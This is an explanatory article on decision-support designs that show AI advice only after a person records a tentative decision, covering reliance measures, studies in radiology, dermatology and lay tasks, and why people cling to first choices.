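# Showing machine advice after a person has decided: how it limits overreliance, and why first choices are hard to change

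## What it means to give advice after a decision

Decision-support software gives a person an answer, a score or a warning, but leaves the decision to them. Usually the machine's answer is on the screen while the person is still thinking. In a decide-first design, the person records a tentative decision before seeing any machine output, then sees the machine's answer and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Designers choose this order mainly to stop people from adopting whatever the machine produces, including its mistakes. The drawback is that people who have committed themselves to an answer tend to stay with it, even when the machine is right.

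### One case, step by step

A radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a man who has come in short of breath. The hospital's software has already analysed the image, but it shows nothing until she records her own finding. She looks for a collapsed lung, finds none, and records "no collapse" with a confidence of 70 percent. The software then reports a small collapse at the top of the left lung and outlines the region. She looks at the image again and can keep her finding or adopt the software's. Whatever she signs at this point is the final decision. A CT scan the next day shows which finding was correct.

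The software's finding in this case is an alternative suggestion, a machine option that appears after the tentative decision and differs from it. If she adopts it, she has made a switch. If the software had also found no collapse, she would have gone through the same steps but had no alternative to switch to.

The procedure can also be used for tasks without images. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes it for accountants who consult a large language model. The accountant first records a conclusion, the key evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. Until then, the interface hides the model's panel and shows the status "estimate pending".

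### Other orders and their names

In a concurrent design, the case and the machine's output appear together, so the radiologist sees the outlined region the first time she looks at the X-ray. In a machine-first design, she learns the software's finding before she forms any judgment, for instance from a worklist that flags the patient before she opens the image. An on-demand design hides the output until she asks for it. She may ask before making up her mind, so this design guarantees a tentative decision only if the software also requires one.

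Research groups use different names for the design that shows advice alongside the case and the design that shows it after the person has decided. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of X-ray reading, calls them the "one-step workflow" and the "two-step workflow". *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) calls them "concurrent" and "serial". An ultrasound study covered in Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* used "independent" for the first design and "sequential" for the second, although doctors in the first design have no chance to judge independently of the advice.

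In the systematic review *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues (2025) sorted the field's experiments into seven patterns of interaction. Their "AI-follow assistance" is the decide-first design, and their "request-driven assistance" is the on-demand design. Their term "AI-first assistance" is misleading because it refers to showing the case and the output at the same time, which is the concurrent design. The taxonomy has no separate class for output that arrives before the case. Other writers use "second opinion", "second reader" or "delayed recommendation" when the person answers first.

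*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a related procedure without advice, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and the AI doesn't influence the human judgment. In a decide-first design, the person's judgment is independent only until the advice appears. The person then has to work out whether the advice is any good, as in every other advisory design.

### Overreliance, underreliance and two of their causes

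Researchers now use "reliance" to mean something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. The two don't always match. For example, a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser may still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Overreliance means accepting machine advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting machine advice that is right.

Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking, is one cause of overreliance, but not the only one, since a careful person can examine a wrong suggestion at length and still believe it. Anchoring is the influence of an early value or answer on a later judgment. The machine's finding can be the anchor when it comes first or with the case. When the radiologist has already written "no collapse", her own entry can be the anchor, which helps her keep a correct answer but also makes a wrong one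 harder to change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns, "An initial position is not ground truth," and treats the net effect as an open question.

### Eight ways a case can end

For a yes-or-no finding, the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers label these combinations. The older practice compares only the machine's answer with the final one. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) also considers the first answer, which removes half of the labels.

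| First answer | Machine | Final answer | What the person did | Label if the first answer is unknown | Label of Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept the first answer | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept the first answer | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
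| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept the agreed answer | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned the agreed answer | Underreliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept the agreed answer | Overreliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned the agreed answer | Appropriate reliance | None |

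Once a person's first answer is known, good reliance means either switching from a wrong answer to correct advice or keeping a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

The four rows in which person and machine agree from the start get no label because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice. A radiologist who wrote "no collapse", saw that the software agreed and kept that answer may have relied on the software heavily or ignored it. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which reports an experiment on telling colds, influenza and dengue apart. The older practice is worst at handling shared errors, where both are wrong in the same way. It counts these as overreliance, although the person made the mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between advice that leads a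 doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and advice that repeats an error the doctor had already made.

Researchers have not settled on this scheme. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the older labels and ten use the labels of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use a scheme that does label all eight endings, based on whether the machine's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

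### From single cases to rates

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 X-rays. On 70 of them her first answer matches the software's, with both right on 63 and both wrong on 7. They disagree on the other 30, where the software is right 18 times and she is right 12 times. Alone, she would have gotten 75 right and the software 81. After seeing the advice, she switches to the software's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where it is right and 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. She keeps her answer wherever the two agreed.

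The simplest measure is the switch rate. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write it as a fraction of the cases that began in disagreement:

switch rate = switches to the machine's answer / cases of initial disagreement = 15 / 30 = 50 percent

The two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced split those cases according to who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 12 / 18 = 67 percent

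relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 9 / 12 = 75 percent

Her final score is 63 + 12 + 9 = 84, higher than she or the software would have scored alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results that beat both individual scores.

Suppose a colleague with the same first answers also switches 15 times, but on 6 of the 18 cases of right advice and 9 of the 12 cases of wrong advice. His switch rate is again 50 percent, but his relative AI reliance is 33 percent and his relative self-reliance is 25 percent. His final score is 72, three points lower than it would have been without the software. The switch rate measures how readily people switch, so it can't show whether they switch in the right cases.

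If the first radiologist had worked in a concurrent design and given the same 100 final answers, a researcher would find ten cases in which her answer matched a wrong machine answer. She would have made seven of those errors without the software, and it would have misled her in the other three, but the researcher could not tell which were which from the final answers alone. A comparison group working without the software would show its average effect on accuracy, but not the cases in which the advice changed someone's mind.

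Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, received the software's verdict after each first answer, and could then revise. The researchers picked the reviews so that the software was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.59 percent and relative self-reliance was 71.87 percent. With only two possible answers, anyone who doesn't keep a right answer has switched to a wrong one. So when the advice differed from their first answer, these participants switched about 30 percent of the time if the advice was right and about 28 percent of the time if it was wrong, which means they hardly told the two apart. The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but that reading is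 doubtful because the figure mostly reflects a general reluctance to switch. The participants' accuracy went from 55.5 percent before the advice to 53.9 percent after it.

A second group also saw the words that had most influenced the software's output. This group's relative AI reliance was 38.87 percent and its relative self-reliance was 69.45 percent. Participants therefore switched to the advice about 39 percent of the time when it was right and 31 percent when it was wrong, which shows some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. Either measure alone would have hidden the difference between the groups, because a person who never switches scores 100 percent on self-reliance and one who always switches scores 100 percent on AI reliance.

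Comparisons between studies depend on the denominator and the number of answer options. Raees and Papangelis define the overreliance rate as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements. For the radiologist that is 3 out of 30, or 10 percent, whereas dividing by the 12 cases in which overreliance was possible gives 25 percent. With more than two options, the person and the software can disagree and both be wrong, as when a participant in the disease experiment first answers "cold", the software's advice is "influenza" and the patient has dengue. Neither answer is worth relying on, so the case counts toward the switch rate but not toward either relative measure.

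### When the answer is a number

Estimates of size, price or probability allow a finer measure, because a person can move part of the way. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A doctor measures a tumour at 20 millimetres, the software estimates 30, and the doctor settles on 24. The weight given to the advice is then (24 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 0.5 means the doctor split the difference, and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, which is the numerical version of the problem with agreed answers.

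The formula can turn a small adjustment into an enormous weight when the first estimate and the advice are close together. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, which researchers commonly reset to zero, and this raises the average slightly. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy. If the tumour is actually 28 millimetres, the doctor improved the estimate but should have moved further; if it is 19, the revision made the estimate worse.

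### Where the procedure comes from, and how common it is

Psychologists used this order long before AI advice was a research subject. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one participant, the judge, is responsible for the decision and another, the advisor, can only recommend. Typically the judge forms an opinion, hears the advice and then gives a final answer, so that experimenters can isolate what the advice changed. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, note that most research on advice between humans has used this set-up, and their review applies the same questions to machine advisors. The approach also has a separate origin in medicine, where expert systems criticised a treatment plan the doctor had already drawn up.

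A current trial closely follows the original pattern. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation, and picked out the features the explanation had highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

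The decide-first design is less common in experiments than the concurrent design, though the gap varies by field. Gomez and colleagues screened thousands of papers published between 2013 and June 2023 and kept 105 articles, which contained 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The concurrent design appeared in 67 of these, about half. The decide-first design appeared in 28 and the on-demand design in 25, with some overlap because a sequence can combine several patterns. In another 16, the machine offered only related information, such as a risk score, and left the answer to the person. Healthcare studies used the concurrent design 14 times and decide-first 4 times. Decide-first was more common only in artificial laboratory tasks, by 8 to 7. These are counts of experiments, so they do not show what hospitals or banks have installed.

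Raees and Papangelis found nearly the reverse: 20 of their 22 studies had people answer before seeing the advice. They had selected studies that measure whether reliance is appropriate, and most such measures need a first answer. In much of this research, experimenters had people decide first so that they could measure reliance, and did not compare that order with any other. Asking for an answer first can change how a person treats the advice that follows, so it may affect the reliance being measured. Correct advice swayed the readers of hotel reviews 30 percent of the time, but those readers had already committed themselves to an answer, and the figure may not apply to people who see the verdict and the review together.

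## How deciding first limits overreliance

Researchers have three explanations for why people might accept wrong advice less often when they decide first. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

One explanation is that the person examines the evidence before the machine's answer can direct their attention. A radiologist who sees an outlined region from the start may study that region and skim the rest. If she reads the X-ray alone first, she can check the software's finding against her own. She should then reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If this explanation is right, she doesn't need to record an answer, because any delay that leaves her alone with the image should help.

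Another explanation is anchoring. When people decide first, they anchor on their own answer instead of the machine's. An anchor influences people equally whether it is right or wrong, so deciding first should lower agreement with the machine both when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Overreliance would fall, underreliance would rise, and the effect on accuracy would depend on how often the machine is right.

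The last explanation is that deciding first makes disagreement with the advice obvious. Someone who sees the advice early may never notice that they would have answered differently. Someone who has already recorded an answer notices the conflict and needs a reason to keep that answer or switch. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, expected people in this position to be curious about why the software disagreed. If so, people should spend extra time on disagreements and switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice.

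### Replacing ingredients in a meal

Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, it failed to detect that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

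Some participants worked without the system. Two concurrent designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of them also showed the system's confidence when that confidence was low. Three other designs held the suggestion back. In "update", participants made their own decision before seeing it. In "wait", they saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. In "on demand", they had to click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps that interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Each participant worked in two randomly chosen conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, and the system was wrong on three of the 12.

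| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Concurrent designs | Designs that held the suggestion back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong choice as the system | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Holding the suggestion back reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but most of it remained. On the meals the system got wrong, people without any AI still chose the right ingredient almost twice as often. Both percentages include cases where a person made the same error as the system independently, because the researchers counted every match with a wrong suggestion as overreliance.

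Overall accuracy was practically the same in both groups of designs. Since the system was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that participants were right on about 72 percent of the meals it got right in the concurrent designs, and about 67 percent when the suggestion came late. This rough calculation suggests that people who rejected more wrong suggestions also rejected more right ones, as the anchoring explanation predicts.

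The experiment is weaker evidence for the decide-first design than its frequent citation suggests. The published figures combine that design, called "update", with two others, "wait" and "on demand", and the three did not differ significantly. If waiting works as well as recording an answer, the benefit probably comes from examining the evidence rather than from committing to a view. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the three designs were equally effective.

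The paper also reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Participants rated the designs that held the suggestion back as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but those differences could be due to chance. The claim relies more on a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked their system more did worse when it was wrong.

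Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Overreliance fell from 77 to 57 percent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 percent among low scorers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the designs mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. But on the meals the system got wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 percent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. The gap between the groups appears mainly in the full task, where participants also had to find the best replacement.

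### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

*Who Goes First?* tested how the timing of machine advice affects specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The software gave a confidence for every finding and flagged those at 60 percent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this advice alongside the X-ray from the start, and eight saw it only after marking their own findings.

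Radiologists' final answers matched the software's on 91 percent of findings in the concurrent design and 89 percent in the decide-first design. The difference looks small partly because most findings were absent and both usually answered "no". When the software flagged a finding, radiologists marked it as present 71 percent of the time in the concurrent design and 65 percent in the decide-first design.

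The researchers also analyzed separately the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain. When the software was right about these, accuracy was 96 percent in the concurrent design and 94 percent in the decide-first design. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62 and 66 percent, respectively. Deciding first lowered accuracy by two points when the advice was right and raised it by four when it was wrong. At those rates, it would raise overall accuracy only if the software were wrong more than a third of the time, and this software was right on 94 percent of all findings. The study was too small to measure these differences precisely, so the one-third figure is illustrative.

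The radiologists' behavior fits the conflict explanation poorly. Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, and they revised about 5 percent of those that differed from the software's. They often spent little time on the software's output once it appeared. They were also less likely to seek a second opinion when they marked a finding that the software had not flagged, asking for one 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent in the concurrent design. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the rates were 9 and 22 percent. These rates are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

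A comparison of critical and non-critical findings gives some support to the idea that examining the evidence first matters. Radiologists marked flagged critical findings as present at almost the same rate in both designs, 67 percent of the time in the concurrent design and 65 percent in the decide-first design. For flagged non-critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. Radiologists may look carefully for life-threatening conditions whether or not the advice is on the screen, so the order may matter mainly where they would otherwise skim. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

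Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they decided first or used the concurrent design. Those who decided first called the software useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the concurrent group, and felt that it helped their speed less.

### Laypeople and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The software was right on ten of them. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named up to three likely diagnoses for each of 12 images, and the software was right on about 79 percent.

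The researchers randomly assigned participants to "Human-First" or "AI-First". Human-First is a decide-first design, while AI-First is concurrent because participants saw the image and the suggestion together. To equalise effort, the AI-First group also answered twice, the second time with the suggestion hidden.

Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. For laypeople, the estimated effect of deciding first was +0.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +2.6), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. For physicians, the estimate was −2 points (−9.1 to +5), so a moderate effect remains possible.

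Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every image that the software got wrong. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher when the suggestion came with the image than when it came after they had decided. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw a large language model's plain-language explanation of the suggestion. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. For physicians who saw the suggestion with no explanation, the adjusted difference was practically zero.

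Descriptions of this result vary in strength. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news item from the lead author's department, states that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when the suggestion came first. The published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The abstract's wording fits the data better. The measure is also crude, because it counts people as deferential even if they would have missed the same images alone. Without the software, the physicians' top diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. At that rate, 78 percent of them would miss both of any two given cases without any machine influence.

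Deciding first gave the laypeople limited protection against wrong suggestions. In the decide-first group, a wrong suggestion without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points from the first answer to the final one. With a language model's explanation, the drop was 21.1 points. Right suggestions raised accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and 13.4 points with one. Overall accuracy rose because the software was right on ten of the 12 images.

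Wrong suggestions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the software against it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. That would suggest that examining the evidence first protects people, at least if they know what to look for. But the physicians' initial accuracy was only 11.5 percent, so they had few correct answers to lose, and their task differed from the laypeople's. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. This suggests that experience does reduce deference, but by much less than the comparison with laypeople implies.

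### Small effects, null results and tired participants

Earlier experiments with laypeople also found small effects or none. In 2019, Green and Chen had people assess the risk that defendants would reoffend and that borrowers would not repay. Buçinca and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people decide better when they answer before seeing the recommendation, but *Who Goes First?* describes the gains as marginal. It also mentions a similar experiment that its first author, Riccardo Fogliato, published with other colleagues in 2021. That experiment found no anchoring, and people performed no differently whether they answered before or after seeing the recommendation.

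Experiments may also create some of the overreliance that deciding first reduces. Participants often work through dozens of similar cases in one sitting and may stop paying attention. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues examined this with 47 people who read 50 short biographies and chose the occupation of each biography's subject from five options. An AI prediction appeared above each biography. The biographies came in ten blocks of five, each with one wrong prediction, so that the researchers could track overreliance over time.

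Overreliance rose by roughly 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, while participants spent less time on each biography. To test whether fatigue was the cause, the researchers had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. This made no clear difference, but participants found the many sessions annoying, so the short sessions may have been no less tiring. Overreliance may also have risen because people come to trust software more as they use it.

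Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the order of advice and decision, so their experiment doesn't show whether deciding first limits overreliance. It does help show where the other results might apply. If overreliance grows with repetition, the meal experiment may apply better to a radiologist with a long worklist than to a doctor who consults the software twice a day.

### Anchoring or sensible updating

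The word "anchoring" implies a mistake, but following advice from an accurate source often isn't one. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises this objection to a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class with advice from an AI model. The researchers told participants that the model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases to match, but it was right only about 60 percent of the time in the main task. When participants followed wrong predictions, the researchers called it anchoring bias. Collins argues that participants had good reason to follow a model they had been told and shown was 85 percent accurate.

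A short calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person has a well-founded confidence *c* in their own, the machine is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree:

odds that the machine is right = a(1 − c) / [(1 − a)c]

These odds are greater than 1 exactly when *a* is greater than *c*, so the person should switch whenever the machine is more likely to be right than they are. If *c* is 0.70 and *a* is 0.85, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 in the machine's favour. If the machine's true accuracy is 0.60, the odds are about 0.64 to 1, and the person should keep their answer. Someone who believed the 0.85 figure would therefore switch and lose accuracy, even though their reasoning was sound.

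Collins also points out that in Rastogi's second experiment, people followed fewer right predictions in the same conditions where they followed fewer wrong ones, so performance was largely the same. He thinks the more common problem is that people give good advice too little weight. As support, he cites Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But following poor advice can also cause that result, so it doesn't show which problem is more common.

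The veterinary data are better evidence for his view. In the decide-first design, the radiologists' final answers differed from the software's on 11 percent of findings. A finding is either present or absent, so one side must be right in each disagreement. Since the software scored 94 percent and the radiologists 90 percent, the software must have been right in about two thirds of these cases. By the study's standard, the majority view of other radiologists, the participants gave the advice too little weight.

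How much weight people give to advice doesn't show why they relied on it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an estimate from software. The software's estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats this as anchoring but notes that giving independent advice a weight of 50 percent is generally rational. The software's influence grew under time pressure, which could be anchoring or a reasonable response to having less time to look.

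Someone who only updates on evidence should reach the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. If people give different final answers when they see the machine's advice from the start than when they see it after deciding, even though the information is the same, something other than the evidence is influencing them. That difference alone doesn't show which group is making the mistake, because people may stick too closely to their own first answer or to the machine's. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the person and the machine are right at each level of the person's confidence, and therefore when switching to the machine's answer improves accuracy.

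Researchers could also vary the machine's accuracy and report it truthfully. As accuracy rises, people who update should switch much more often, while people who anchor should respond less. Advice that participants know to be random would be a stricter test, because it should affect their answers only through anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman came close to this test in 1974, when they spun a rigged wheel in front of participants and then asked what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45 percent.

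*Who Goes First?* compares a concurrent design, in which radiologists saw the software's advice from the start, with a decide-first design. In both, radiologists could see the software's confidence, and a red triangle appeared once it reached 60 percent. Findings at 59 and 61 percent have almost the same evidence behind them, so someone weighing the evidence should treat them almost alike. But the estimated chance that a radiologist would mark a finding as present jumped at the threshold, by 24 percentage points in the concurrent design and 11 in the decide-first design. Radiologists may have had some reason to trust the developers' threshold, but that reason applied equally in both designs, so it doesn't easily explain the difference by itself. Anchoring could explain it, but so could attention, because a red triangle that is visible from the start also draws attention to the finding.

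### Placeholder answers

A required first answer can limit overreliance only if the person has put some thought into it. Someone who just wants the machine's answer can click any option, or leave a preset value in place, and move on. They haven't examined the evidence or formed a view to weigh against the machine's answer, so in practice the design is no different for them from one that shows the machine's answer first.

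Placeholder answers also make the records misleading. Suppose a person enters random answers in a task with two options and then always copies software that is right 80 percent of the time. Their recorded accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, and their relative AI reliance is 100 percent. An auditor who saw only those figures would conclude that the person had made independent judgments and improved them with good advice. The person's relative self-reliance of zero would be a warning sign, but someone who thought hard and then always deferred would get the same score.

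There is little direct evidence on how often people enter a placeholder just to see the machine's answer. In the veterinary study, every finding started at "no" with a likelihood of 0 percent, and about three quarters of the likelihoods in the two designs combined stayed at 0. The researchers could not tell whether radiologists were certain that those findings were absent or hadn't bothered to change the default. Only about 7 percent of the findings were present, so even a careful radiologist would leave most values near zero. The decide-first group's later behaviour also suggests that placeholders were uncommon. People who skip ahead to get the machine's answer would presumably adopt it, but these radiologists kept about 95 percent of their answers that differed from the software's.

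The laypeople in the dermatology experiment got 69.7 percent of images right before seeing any advice, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, so most of them can't have been clicking at random. In the meal experiment, however, Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 paid recruits, almost one in five, for choosing an ingredient that wasn't on the plate in more than 55 percent of questions. These recruits answered carelessly, though not necessarily to get to the AI's suggestion. An employer who introduces a decide-first design can't exclude careless staff in the same way.

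An employer could compare staff's first answers with those of people who work without the software, and check whether staff answer too quickly to have read the case. Removing preset values would also help, because staff would then at least have to choose "no" for it to be recorded.

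## Why people keep their first choice

People tend to keep a tentative decision once they have put some thought into it. The veterinary radiologists kept about 95 percent of the findings that the software contradicted, even though the software was right more often than they were. Psychologists call it egocentric discounting when people give their own opinion more weight than someone else's without good reason to think it more accurate.

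Some people keep their first choice because they misjudge the advice and believe their own answer is more likely to be right. Others suspect that the advice is right but don't switch for other reasons, such as the effort, regret or loss of face involved. Better information about the machine's accuracy could correct a misjudgment, but it would do little for someone afraid of looking foolish.

Designers also need to know when people start to resist changing their first choice. If forming an opinion is enough, people using a concurrent design will also resist the advice if they judge the case before reading it. If the resistance starts only once people record an answer, the decide-first design causes it by asking them to record one.

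### Estimating calories without knowing the food

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, compared people who had their own opinion with people who couldn't form one. In Study 1, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a small bonus for each estimate within 15 percent of the correct figure. About half saw the food's name, entered an estimate, and then saw five other people's estimates, picked at random by a computer from a pool of 100, before they could revise their own. The other students saw six such estimates, but a letter replaced the food's name, so they had nothing to base their own opinion on.

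| Estimate | Average error (calories) |
|---|---|
| Food named, before advice | 91.2 |
| Food named, after advice | 76.2 |
| Food not named | 66.0 |
| Simple average of the six available estimates | About 55 |

Advice helped the students who knew the food, but the students who didn't know it did even better. Students who knew the food left 52.5 percent of their first estimates unchanged, while those who didn't know it settled on the first estimate in their list only 12.3 percent of the time.

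Not knowing the food helped because it made students weight the six estimates more equally. Each estimate contains some random error, and averaging cancels part of it. A student's own first estimate was no better than a stranger's, so it should have gotten about a sixth of the weight and the other five together the rest, which is a weight on advice of 0.83. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that the average of two randomly chosen estimates misses by 74.1 calories and the average of three by 66.8. Students who knew the food therefore ended up about as accurate with six estimates as they could have been by averaging two.

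The researchers attribute this to people knowing more about the reasons for their own estimates than about the reasons for someone else's. A student who estimates that an orange has 100 calories knows why she chose that figure and how sure she is. If someone else says 320, she sees the number but not the reasoning, so she discounts it. This explanation fits the experiment with hotel reviews, where readers switched to correct advice more often when the software highlighted the words behind its verdict. It also fits the finding that people give good advisers more weight than poor ones, which would be hard to explain by stubbornness alone.

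The students didn't notice that their own opinions were making their estimates less accurate. Those who knew the food were less accurate than those who didn't, but they rated their chance of being within 15 percent of the correct figure higher, at 56 percent compared with 47 percent.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that a person who knows more than the advisers has good reason to discount their advice. The students in their experiment took advice from people like themselves, so the experiment can't show how much a specialist should defer to software.

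### Forming an opinion or recording it

In Study 1, students who knew the food had also typed in a first estimate, so their resistance could have come from having an opinion or from typing it in. Study 2 dropped the first estimate, so all 89 students saw six estimates straight away and gave only a final answer. The groups differed only in whether they saw the food's name. Students who saw it were off by 76.0 calories on average, and students who didn't were off by 66.1, almost exactly the same gap as in Study 1.

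This result occurred even though the students had no earlier answer on record to defend and no number of their own on the screen to anchor them. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an estimate in their heads without being asked, and then favour the advice closest to it. If so, a concurrent design doesn't prevent egocentric discounting in anyone who can form a quick impression of the case.

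However, the evidence has a gap because neither study randomly assigned some people to record an opinion and others to keep it to themselves. Also, all the students had practised entering their own estimates for five foods before the main task, which may have encouraged them to keep making estimates silently.

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, compared people who wrote down a first estimate with people who didn't. They showed 54 people, mostly students, a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them according to how closely they estimated the number. Twenty-eight wrote down an estimate, and an experimenter came round to record it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth, before giving a final answer.

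The information people received, the figure 2,615, was valuable because only five of the 28 who had written an estimate had come closer to the true number, 3,000. But only 28 percent of that group's final answers fell within 300 of 2,615, compared with 54 percent in the group that had written nothing. The final answers of those who had written an estimate were also about 512 peas further from the truth on average. The experiment was small, but Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down a first estimate substantially reduced the accuracy of final beliefs. They attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently.

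The two research teams explain their results differently, but the results are compatible. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compared having an opinion with having none. Falk and Zimmermann compared people who recorded an estimate with people who did not, and assumed that the second group had formed one too. That assumption may be wrong. Most people have some idea of the calories in an orange as soon as they read the word, but someone looking at a bowl of peas may think only "a lot" until an experimenter asks for a number. If so, writing down an estimate mattered because it made people form an opinion, and both experiments show the effect of having one.

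Recording an estimate might also make people want to stay consistent with it, depending on the setting. The pea estimators handed their estimate to a person and did not know they would be able to change it, whereas the students estimating calories typed theirs into a computer and, after the first food, knew they would get a chance to revise.

An older experiment suggests that writing down a judgment has an effect beyond that of forming one. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students match a line with one of three others after hearing the answers of three people who were secretly working for the researchers. On 12 of 18 trials, those three all gave the same wrong answer. In one series, the lines stayed in view and the right answer was easy to see, so the students almost certainly formed an opinion even if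 they didn't write it down. Those who wrote nothing gave the group's wrong answer on an average of 3.00 of the 12 trials, compared with 0.92 for those who had first written their judgment on an unsigned sheet. But these students were under social pressure to agree, so writing may have helped them report what they could plainly see rather than changed how they weighed advice.

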